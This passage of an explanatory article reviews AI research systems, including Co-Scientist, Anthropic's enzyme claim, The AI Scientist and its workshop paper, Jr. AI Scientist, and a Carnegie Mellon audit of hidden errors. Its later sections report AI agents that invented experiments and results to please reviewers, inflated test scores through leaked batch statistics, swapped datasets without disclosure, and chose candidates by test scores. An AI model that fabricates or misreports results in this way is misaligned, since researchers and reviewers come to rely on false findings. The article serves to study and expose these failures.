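Later work has tried to use test results to improve the ideas. In early 2026 Si and a larger team built software that automatically implements a model's ideas and returns the results to it. Within ten rounds, this search found a way of training a language model that scored 69.4 percent on the target task, against 48.0 percent for the standard method. Training the idea-writing model directly on the results worked less well, improving its average idea but not its best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the overall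 spread of model-written ideas with the spread of ideas in human papers. This can show that models favour certain kinds of idea, but not whether the ideas work.

### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist also uses a tournament, which it runs repeatedly while it develops the hypotheses. Google first described the system in February 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) announced its publication in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, together with a tool that gives individual researchers access to it. Co-Scientist consists of several agents, each a copy of the language model Gemini 2.0 with different instructions.

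A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language and can attach papers or set conditions. One agent then generates hypotheses by building on relevant papers it finds on the web and by drawing ideas from imaginary debates it writes between experts.

A second agent criticises each hypothesis. It first screens the hypothesis quickly, without outside sources, and then searches the literature for evidence that the idea is wrong or already known. For a deeper review, it splits the hypothesis into its assumptions and assesses each one separately. It can also check whether the hypothesis would explain puzzling results in published experiments.

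The surviving hypotheses enter the tournament. A ranking agent compares two at a time on novelty, correctness and testability, and picks the better one. It writes a debate of several turns before choosing between highly ranked hypotheses, and makes a single comparison for the others.

The results feed into an Elo rating, a system devised for chess players. Suppose hypotheses $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$. The expected score of $A$, which is roughly its chance of winning, is

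$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After the match, the new rating of $A$ is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating.

In Co-Scientist, a new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. Suppose it is compared with one rated 1400, and $K = 32$, a common value in chess. Its expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{0.5})$, or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains $32 \times 0.76$, or about 24 points, and the ratings become 1224 and 1376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because its expected score was already low.

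Another agent then revises the leading hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps from the literature. Each revision joins the original in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea. A further agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the instructions for the next round. The cycle can repeat for as long as the scientist is willing to pay for computing time.

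All of this happens in text, apart from anything the scientist contributes. The literature searches bring in the results of old experiments, but no new observations enter the cycle. The same underlying model writes the hypotheses, criticises them and judges the matches, which makes correlated errors more likely.

An Elo rating also measures only relative standing. One hypothesis gains the points that the other loses, so a tournament among fifty false hypotheses would still produce a winner with a high rating. A rise in the best rating over a long run shows that the judge favors the later hypotheses over the earlier ones, which may be closer to the truth or just better matched to that judge's preferences.

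Google tested Co-Scientist's tournament ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answers were right 78.4 percent of the time on the hardest subset. This is evidence that the tournament favours correct answers. But specialists already knew the answers to these questions, which is not the case for research hypotheses.

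Google also asked experts to compare Co-Scientist's proposals with those of other language models on 11 research goals, and the experts preferred Co-Scientist's. These were opinions about untested proposals, like the AI ideas' initial scores in the Stanford study, which later fell.

### Leukaemia drugs and liver fibrosis

Most of the hypotheses that Google tested in the laboratory proposed new uses for existing drugs. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and the drug-finding system Robin as "largely straightforward" predictions that a particular drug will work for a particular disease, and this simplicity makes them easy to test.

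Co-Scientist ranked existing drugs as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and cancer specialists chose five from near the top of the list. Google reported in 2025 that three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The strongest, the melanoma drug binimetinib, halved cell survival in one cell line at 7 nanomolar, a concentration low enough to be relevant to treatment.

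Some of these drugs already had laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, so Google then asked for candidates that had none. Experts chose three, and only KIRA6 worked. This experimental compound blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. It halved survival at 13 nanomolar in the most sensitive of three cell lines, but needed far higher concentrations in the other two.

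Four of the eight candidates worked across both rounds. Because experts helped choose the drugs, this rate can't be credited to the tournament alone. Many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so a better test would also have included low-ranked drugs and some that the experts had picked without help. If a third of randomly chosen cancer drugs killed these cells, four successes out of eight would be weak evidence that the tournament helped.

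The cells' deaths do not confirm the proposed explanation, because KIRA6 also blocks KIT, a protein that drives some leukaemias, and could have killed the cells that way instead.

The *Nature* paper adds tests of drug combinations. A press release from Nature Asia notes that the drugs would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* likewise accepts the claim that Co-Scientist "generated candidates that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings", which is much weaker than a claim to have found a treatment.

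The liver study did compare Co-Scientist's suggestions with a human expert's. Liver fibrosis is scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, which causes more than 1.4 million deaths a year, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked Co-Scientist for ways to treat fibrosis through epigenetics, the chemical changes that alter a gene's activity without altering its sequence. The system proposed three kinds of target, and Peltz chose two more from the literature.

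Peltz's team tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in a dish. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. Neither of Peltz's own choices worked. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use against a rare lymphoma.

PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* quotes the researchers as saying that they used a single prompt and its response. This rules out one form of post-hoc selection, in which researchers run many trials and report only the best. Still, five targets are very few. If two of the five were going to work, Co-Scientist would have had a 30 percent chance of including both among its three by picking at random.

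The targets may not have been new either. Steven O'Reilly of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that the drugs were all well established as antifibrotic and that there was nothing new in the proposal. Co-Scientist had suggested BRD4, a protein that helps to switch genes on, but a 2015 paper had already named it as a target for treating liver fibrosis. Vorinostat could still prove useful to patients, but the result is weaker evidence that the system can predict something nobody knew.

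### How bacteria share a piece of DNA

Co-Scientist's best-known result came from a puzzle about bacteria. Viruses called phages infect bacteria by attaching with a tail and injecting DNA from a protein shell. Some bacteria carry pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can build their own shells but not tails. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how nearly identical cf-PICIs had ended up in different species of bacteria, since a phage usually infects only a narrow range of hosts.

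After about a decade of work on these elements, the team had an answer from experiments it had not yet published. The shells can pick up tails from several kinds of phage, and the tail determines which species the particle can enter, so a cf-PICI can reach new hosts by changing tails.

Penadés gave Co-Scientist the question with a short background document and some references. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first was that the shells interact with the tails of a broad range of phages. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

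This test was fair in one important respect, because the experiments were finished but their result was not public. Co-Scientist could have been wrong, and the researchers would have known at once. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their result, but the match gave them no new biological fact, and one success does not show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

The dispute is over how much of the answer Co-Scientist already had. The Imperial team had stated in the title of a 2023 paper that these elements steal phage tails "to spread in nature", and the system's input included that paper. According to *New Scientist*, the team thought at the time that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also use tails from outside the cell. Co-Scientist may therefore have reached the right answer partly because it did not account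 for a supposed restriction that had held the researchers back.

Penadés accepts that all the pieces had already been published separately, and credits the system with putting them together. He says the other AI systems his team tried did not find the answer, even though some had a paper describing it. He thinks Co-Scientist suggests things that researchers had not thought of.

Combining published findings is a normal way to arrive at a hypothesis, and the Imperial team had not combined these in 2023 despite their expertise in the field. But comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the team's ten years is misleading, because much of that decade went into establishing the facts that Co-Scientist was given at the start and running the experiments that showed its answer was right. A run without the 2023 paper would better test how far the system can get by itself.

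### Anthropic's enzyme system

A similar dispute broke out in September 2026, this time over unpublished research. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an unusual pattern of repeated DNA and later turned it into a gene-editing tool.

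According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template. From these they picked 3,500 candidate systems, then narrowed the list to 20 and described those in written reports.

One of the 20 came from phages and combined a reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so the claim to novelty was based on the repeats and the neighbouring gene.

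Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times, says the team had known of the repeats for more than a year and had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". They had published none of this but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used the information to train later models.

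Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and had not given its molecular biology team access to them. Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, but said he was not alleging deliberate copying and could not prove it. He thought it more plausible that Anthropic's search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement implied. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he is giving up Claude anyway.

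The technical report partly supports his point about human direction. According to Bot Mutiny, the agents ran the initial search without intervention, but in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system mostly but not entirely by itself. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

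No public evidence shows that anything leaked from Mestre's conversations, and the similarity could have arisen without a leak. The repeats are in the DNA data, so two groups examining the same enzymes could both notice them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many researchers already knew about these systems. If he is right, independent rediscovery is more likely, though Claude's find is also less novel. Anthropic said it knew of no *published* account, which is compatible with Shipman's claim. The agents could not have found the Copenhagen work through a literature search, however careful.

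Other researchers can check whether the repeats exist by looking in the sequences, regardless of the dispute over priority. Finding out what ART does requires laboratory experiments. Human scientists at Anthropic infected bacteria with a phage that carries the system and found that the repeats were copied into distinct short RNA molecules. This suggests that the repeats have some use, but the technical report says that the enzyme had not been shown to be active. As of mid-October 2026, nobody knew what the system does for the phage, and no experiment had shown that it can edit genes.

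## The AI Scientist and its paper that passed workshop review

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist with researchers in Vancouver and Oxford. The system's experiments are programs, so it can test its ideas without a laboratory. In 2025 it wrote a paper about one of its own ideas that had failed, and human reviewers scored the paper highly enough for acceptance at a conference workshop.

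*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which came out in August 2024. A human supplied a short working program as a template, and the system modified it and wrote up the results for less than $15 per paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presents version 2, which writes its own starting code. The *Nature* paper of March 2026 covers both versions.

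### From idea to manuscript

Only one stage of the system runs anything on data. The later stages work from what that stage saved.

| Stage | What it receives | Contact with data |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A research area, earlier ideas, literature searches | None |
| Experiments | One idea with its plan | Runs programs on public or generated datasets |
| Plotting | Saved results and the code | Reads the stored numbers |
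| Writing | Notes, summaries and plots | None directly |
| Review | The finished manuscript | None |

In the ideas stage, a language model builds an archive of proposals. In version 1, it also scores each one for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system checks novelty by searching Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers.

Version 2 then experiments in four steps. It gets a simple prototype to run, tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments, and finishes with ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to see what each contributes. Within each step it runs a tree search in which each node is a program and its results. A model writes the program, which may run for up to an hour. The system marks the node as buggy if the program crashes or if a second model, which can read images, finds a problem in the plots, such as a missing legend.

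The system then picks several nodes to work on at once. It tries to repair buggy nodes and improve working ones. A model chooses the most promising working nodes based on their scores, training curves and plots. The best node at the end of each step becomes the starting point for the next step. Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random numbers so that the paper can report an average and a spread.

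These checks are good at catching programs that crash, but less good at catching ones that run without errors and test the wrong thing, although a model criticises the code after each run.

The writing model fills in a conference paper template using the notes and plots, and searches the literature for citations in up to 20 rounds. It then revises the draft using comments on the figures and formatting.

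### The Automated Reviewer

The developers needed a way to score many papers without exhausting human reviewers. In 2024 Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, review 500 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2022, and compared its verdicts with the real decisions. The best GPT-4o reviewer was far too strict, rejecting 76 percent of the papers the conference had accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, accepted nearly everything. To correct for this, the developers set a minimum score for acceptance, which for GPT-4o was 6 out of 10.

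The newer Automated Reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five separate reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. It then acts as an area chair, weighing the reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, and on papers from 2025, whose decisions could not have been in the model's training data.

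Their main measure is balanced accuracy. If $a$ is the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts, and $r$ the share of rejected papers that it also rejects, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a + r}{2}.$$

Random guessing gives about 50 percent. The human figure comes from NeurIPS 2021, whose organisers sent roughly a tenth of submissions to two separate committees and compared the outcomes.

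| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The balanced accuracies are about the same, but the human committee rejected half of the papers the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted half of the papers ICLR 2025 had rejected. Leniency is the worse fault in a tool for judging machine-written papers, because the main worry is accepting bad work.

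Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beat humans on the F1 score, by 0.67 to 0.49 on the 2025 papers. Correct rejections don't count towards F1, so it favours lenient reviewers. Conferences had accepted about 44 percent of the papers in the 2025 set, so a reviewer that accepted every paper would have scored 0.61.

The developers acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the human and automated figures come from different conferences, but they used the only suitable data available. A more basic limit is that the test measured the Automated Reviewer's agreement with committees that also make mistakes, not its ability to identify correct papers.

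With this tool, the developers found that newer language models produced higher-scoring papers. They compared models released between 2023 and 2025, with three or six papers for each, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The average score also rose with more computing, in a test of four tree search sizes with 30 papers each, but it stayed between roughly 3 and 4 out of 10, which is still a rejection.

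Sakana AI calls the trend across models a "scaling law". Every score came from the Automated Reviewer, whose only input is the manuscript. Newer models' higher scores may well reflect better research, but they could also reflect more persuasive writing about equally weak experiments.

### The workshop trial

For a separate test with human reviewers, the developers chose an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. They got permission from the organisers and the conference leadership, and ethics approval from the University of British Columbia. The organisers told reviewers that a few of the 43 submissions came from an AI, without saying which, and let them opt out.

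The system wrote every word of its three submissions, but people chose which of its ideas to pursue and which manuscripts to submit. According to Yamada and colleagues, the system first proposed about 20 ideas. The team changed the instructions to favour practical applications, got about 20 more, and picked three from the combined pool. The team then ran the whole system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript for each.

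Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does so. That is a fair question, but answering it doesn't show how often an unselected paper would be accepted.

The repository for Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* lists the reviewers' scores:

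| Topic of the paper | Scores out of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to improve generalisation | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Detecting crop pests | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| Mislabelled training data | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The first paper scored above the average acceptance threshold and ranked in about the top 45 percent of submissions. The developers withdrew it after review, as agreed beforehand, because the field had not decided whether to publish fully AI-written papers. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organisers therefore never carried out the final review, which could in theory have rejected it. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

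The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three typical papers would yield about two acceptances on average, and one or none about a fifth of the time. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider says that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into such a venue. The result shows little more than that the system can produce a workshop-level paper.

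The AI Scientist's developers reviewed all three papers themselves and concluded that none met the standard of the main conference. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, told Scientific American that the papers "are okay but not great", and estimated that producing one takes up to 15 hours and costs about $140.

Sakana AI calls The AI Scientist's paper the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review. The Autoscience Institute says ICLR workshops accepted its own system's papers earlier. Sakana AI replies that people had written or edited parts of those papers, and that those papers went to a track with lower requirements.

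### Errors in the accepted paper

The accepted paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. It trained a small neural network to read sums such as "3+4" one symbol at a time and give the answer. The network keeps a running internal summary, its hidden state, which is $h_t$ after the symbol at position $t$. The paper proposed to discourage sudden changes in this summary by training the network to minimise

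$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert h_{t+1} - h_t \rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{main}}$ measures the error in the answers, $T$ is the number of symbols, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea did not work. The ordinary network got about 84 percent of the test sums right, and a stronger penalty brought no improvement and sometimes made it worse.

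The developers then read the code and published what they found. The program had applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the network combines them. This pulls the representations of neighbouring symbols together and does not directly restrain the hidden state. Accuracy may have fallen simply because this made symbols such as a 3 and a plus sign harder to distinguish. The experiment therefore did not test the idea in the paper, even though correct implementation was one of the team's criteria for choosing submissions.

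The test set was faulty too. According to the paper, it contained sums that the network had not seen in training. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times and reported that about 57 percent of the test set overlapped with the training set. The real overlap was probably much higher. Their check used two operators and the digits 1 to 9, which allow only 162 different sums, and nearly all of these will appear among 1,000 random training examples. Counting each distinct test sum once but still dividing by all 200 test sums gives a figure of about 57 percent. A network could do well on this test by memorising answers, so a good score is weak evidence that it can handle new combinations.

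The text also stated that adding attention, a mechanism for weighing different parts of the input, made little difference, but one of the paper's figures showed 100 percent accuracy with attention, well above the ordinary network's. The system includes a model that compares figures with captions and text, but it missed this error. When the developers repeated the experiment with two-digit numbers, accuracy fell to 56 percent with attention and to zero without it.

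Two of the three workshop reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. Neither mentioned the overlap or the contradictory figure. One repeated the false statement that the penalty acts on the hidden state. The other recommended acceptance, but selected a confidence level meaning that they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. The reviewers sensibly asked for a clearer rationale, other kinds of network and more varied tasks, but the worst problems were in the code.

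The developers still judged the paper technically sound and a borderline case for the workshop. That seems generous, since the paper described both the penalty and the test set incorrectly.

### An independent test of version 1

Joeran Beel's group at the University of Siegen, with a colleague in Singapore, had already tried version 1 without the developers' involvement. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the system for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They gave it a template, a small set of film ratings and two starting ideas, and it added ten more ideas.

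The AI Scientist labelled all twelve ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One manuscript had a section that read only "Conclusions Here".

One of the starting ideas was e-fold cross-validation, a method from Beel's group that saves energy by testing a model fewer times. The experiment was supposed to compare several values of $e$, but the program left it at 2 throughout. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, and made the new method look more accurate than the standard one, though Beel and colleagues say the new method's design makes that impossible. The manuscript cited none of the existing papers on the method.

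The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. It gave some valid reasons, such as the use of a single small dataset, but missed the most serious flaws. When Beel and colleagues gave the reviewer ten human-written papers, it rejected nine, including four of the five that conferences had accepted. This fits the developers' finding that GPT-4o is too strict without a cut-off.

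This was a small test that used one template, one dataset and a model from May 2024, and an undergraduate set it up. Beel and colleagues were also impressed by parts of it. The manuscripts cost about $6 each and took 3.5 hours of human work, and the researchers thought a hurried instructor might pass one as student coursework.

Version 2 dealt with some of these weaknesses. It no longer needs a template for each topic, explores many programs instead of following a single line as version 1 did, and repeats its main experiments. By 2026 the developers had also moved to stronger models. In *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, the blogger lovkush objects that version 2 still takes human-written code when generating ideas, but accepts that this code is generic and leaves the system much freer than before. lovkush also quotes a note in Sakana AI's repository that version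 2 "doesn't necessarily produce better papers than v1".

The developers, Lu and colleagues, concede most of the remaining faults and list wrong implementations, weak methods and inaccurate citations among the common failures. They expect better models to fix many of them, but warn that confident false statements have proved surprisingly hard to eliminate.

### Invented experiments in Jr. AI Scientist

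Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) at the University of Tokyo built on version 2 and gave it an easier task. Their system, described in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, starts from a single published paper and its code, much as a new student might. It looks for the paper's limitations, proposes an improvement and revises the program until it beats the original. The team tried three starting papers, with the original authors' permission, and used a stronger coding tool, Claude Code.

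This worked well by automated scores. DeepReviewer, a model trained to imitate expert reviews, gave the three selected papers an average of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 3.30 for public papers by version 1 and 2.75 for those by version 2. None of the three version 2 papers scored above 3.25, and they were probably the workshop submissions. If so, DeepReviewer gave the accepted paper at most 3.25 while human reviewers gave it 6.33, which shows that automated and human reviewers can disagree widely about the same paper.

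Miyai and colleagues picked the best of six papers for each starting point, but all 18 still averaged 5.30. For one starting point, two papers scored higher than the one they selected but contained more invented numbers and claims.

They also saw how such inventions arise. Before finishing a paper, the system gets comments from AI reviewers, and a writing agent revises the text. When a reviewer complained that there were too few ablation studies, the agent often invented some, and the review score rose. The reviewer wanted new experiments, but the request went to an agent whose job was to revise the manuscript.

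Miyai and colleagues tried to stop the agent from inventing data or results by explicitly telling it not to and by giving it fuller, better organised records of the experiments actually run. The records were particularly important because the agent still tended to invent results when it had the instruction but too little information.

Some improvements were false even though the experiments were real. In one task, a program had to separate images of familiar kinds from unfamiliar ones, and the test code supplied the two groups in separate batches. The coding agent repeatedly adjusted the scores using statistics from each batch. Since all the images in a batch came from one group, those statistics helped reveal which group it was. Someone who knew the field would spot this at once, but the program ran without errors and its test score improved.

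The remedies reduced the fabrications but did not end them. Miyai and colleagues compared the three selected papers with the code and result files and found that two described experiments that had never been run. These were all side experiments, which even a human reviewer could easily miss.

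## Errors that the finished paper does not show

The worst faults in The AI Scientist's accepted paper were in its code, and neither of the two published reviews caught them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, tests more systematically what readers of such papers can miss. It audits The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, a research assistant that can go from literature review to written report by itself or with human feedback at any stage. Both systems have public code, so the auditors could follow every step. They kept each system's standard language models, except for The AI Scientist v2's code-writing model, which had been retired and which they replaced with OpenAI's newer o3-mini.

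### An invented task

A language model may have read about any well-known dataset during training. A good result on that dataset could come from memory, and a preference for it could reflect only its fame. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, that as far as they know appears nowhere on the internet.

Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule labels "accept" or "reject". The AI scientist system must develop a program that learns to predict the labels from examples. A rule consists of several conditions that must all hold. A condition can require a certain number of one shape, a certain colour at one position, an odd or even count, or one shape to appear before another.

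Under the rule "there are exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", the sequence green triangle, blue square, yellow triangle, red circle, blue triangle has the label "accept" because it meets both conditions. If the circle were blue, the label would be "reject".

Luo and colleagues wrote the rules and generated the data, so they could control the difficulty and corrupt a known share of the labels. They therefore knew which results an honestly run experiment could not produce.

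### Choosing datasets

In the first test, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets for evaluating its method. The datasets ranged from very easy to very hard but had random five-letter names and appeared in random order. The only clue to their difficulty was the earlier best score listed for each dataset, which Luo and colleagues had set higher for the easier ones.

Agent Laboratory did not use the earlier scores. It made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and 82.4 percent of the time it took the first four datasets on the list. Without the scores, it did so 79.6 percent of the time. The list was in random order, so this did not favour easy datasets in the test, but a real list might well begin with the easiest or most popular ones.

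The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in only about a third of its 1,000 research ideas. Its choices were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty when it did not have the earlier scores. With the scores, the share at the easiest level rose from 18.0 percent to 47.1 percent.

The test allows other explanations for what looks like a search for easy targets. The system was instructed to justify its choice partly by how the datasets suited its "algorithm's strengths", which comes close to inviting a favourable selection. A high earlier score is also harder to beat, so a system aiming to report an improvement would have had a reason to avoid the easy datasets.

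### Test answers and substitute data

Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three sets. The program learns from the training set, the researchers compare versions of it on the validation set, and they measure the final version once on the test set. If information about the test answers leaks into the earlier steps, the final score will be too high.

To detect such leaks, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the validation and test sets. In half of the runs, they did the same to the training set. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80 or 70 percent, because its answers would not match the flipped labels. A much higher score would mean that the program had seen the test answers or that the system had not tested it on the data supplied.

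Neither system looked at the test answers in any of its 20 runs. But Agent Laboratory replaced or cut down the data in two runs, and The AI Scientist v2 did so in five. In three of those five runs, the reported test accuracy was 100 percent, and in another it was 97.48 percent when the highest achievable accuracy was 70 percent. Presumably the substitute data contained no flipped labels.

Neither Agent Laboratory paper disclosed the change, and some of the papers by The AI Scientist v2 did not either. A reader who did not know about the flipped labels would have taken 100 percent for a success. The AI Scientist v2 also reported no training or validation accuracy in any of its 20 runs, so the reader had nothing to compare the test score with.

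Agent Laboratory's logs recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason for the change. For The AI Scientist v2, Luo and colleagues suspect that the system's internal feedback rewards quick routes to a high score, but they did not test this. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, came closer to identifying a cause by giving seven newer models research tasks that they could not complete honestly. When the necessary data were missing, all seven models generated synthetic data instead of reporting that the task was impossible. Removing the instructions that pressured the models to finish cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6 to 3.2 percent. The models still generated synthetic data just as often, but they disclosed it much more often.

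### Choosing metrics

A researcher can also flatter a method by reporting only the measure on which it does best. To test for this, Luo and colleagues invented two equally sensible measures. One is shape-weighted accuracy,

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)},$$

where $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in sequence $S_i$, and the indicator is 1 if the predicted label $\hat{y}_i$ matches the recorded label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. A sequence with four different shapes counts four times as much as a sequence with one. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours.

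Luo and colleagues then made the two measures disagree. In some runs they flipped test labels on sequences with many shapes, which mainly lowers the shape-weighted score. In other runs they flipped labels on sequences with many colours. A system that reports whichever measure looks better would switch measures between the two conditions.

Neither system chose measures to make its results look better, but both chose arbitrarily. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When they listed colour-weighted accuracy first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs and only colour-weighted accuracy in the other three, although the flipped labels had made that the worse score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted others, such as training loss.

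### Post-hoc selection

Post-hoc selection, the reporting of only the best of many trials, can inflate a score even when every trial is genuine. Suppose a system writes 20 programs that are all right 70 percent of the time, and tests each on 100 items. Luck will spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the programs' errors are independent, the best of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the expected top score is

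$$0.70 + 1.87\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.79.$$

If a method's true accuracy is 70 percent and the best of 20 runs on a small test set scores 79 percent, a paper that reports only that run overstates the accuracy by nine points. The reported score will match the code and the output of a real run, so only a record of the other 19 runs can reveal the selection. With a larger test set of 10,000 items, the same selection adds less than one point.

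Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both run several experiments and have a language model that can see the test scores choose which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects and took five candidate experiments from each, picked so that their ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so the candidate that was worst on training and validation had the best test score. A selector that relied on training and validation results would choose the same candidate from both versions.

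The table shows how often each candidate won, in 200 trials per column.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
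| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate when the original scores were used, but chose it in 49 percent of trials when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

The reversed scores were odd, because a program that does well on validation data and badly on similar test data probably has a bug. A careful scientist would look for the bug before choosing any candidate. It was therefore defensible to avoid the top candidate, but not to prefer the one with the worst training and validation results, since its high test score was just as suspicious.

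The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it does not measure how much this inflated the results in the systems' actual papers. With 10,000 test items, luck alone would have inflated them only slightly. The obvious fix is to hide the test scores from the selecting model until it has chosen, as good practice already requires of human researchers.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of newer coding agents, found that their gains over the starting code shrank by two thirds on data from a later year than the one they had tuned on. Some of that loss may reflect real differences between the years rather than selection for high scores. Runs that had broken the rules also produced a disproportionate share of the highest scores, so picking the top run raises the chance of picking one that broke the rules.

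### Whether the systems cheated

Luo and colleagues found no deliberate cheating. The systems left the test answers alone and did not choose metrics based on the results. The faults came from the order of a list, from shortcuts the papers did not mention, and from a model that made selections while it had access to scores it should not have used.

News reports described the findings more harshly after Shah presented the study in Vancouver in May 2026. According to Library Learning Space (2026), Shah told the World Conferences on Research Integrity that both systems had made up data and engaged in "p-hacking", another name for post-hoc selection. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* adds that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly, which the study does not show. The study found that the systems had substituted datasets without disclosing it, and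 the only motive it found in the logs was speed.

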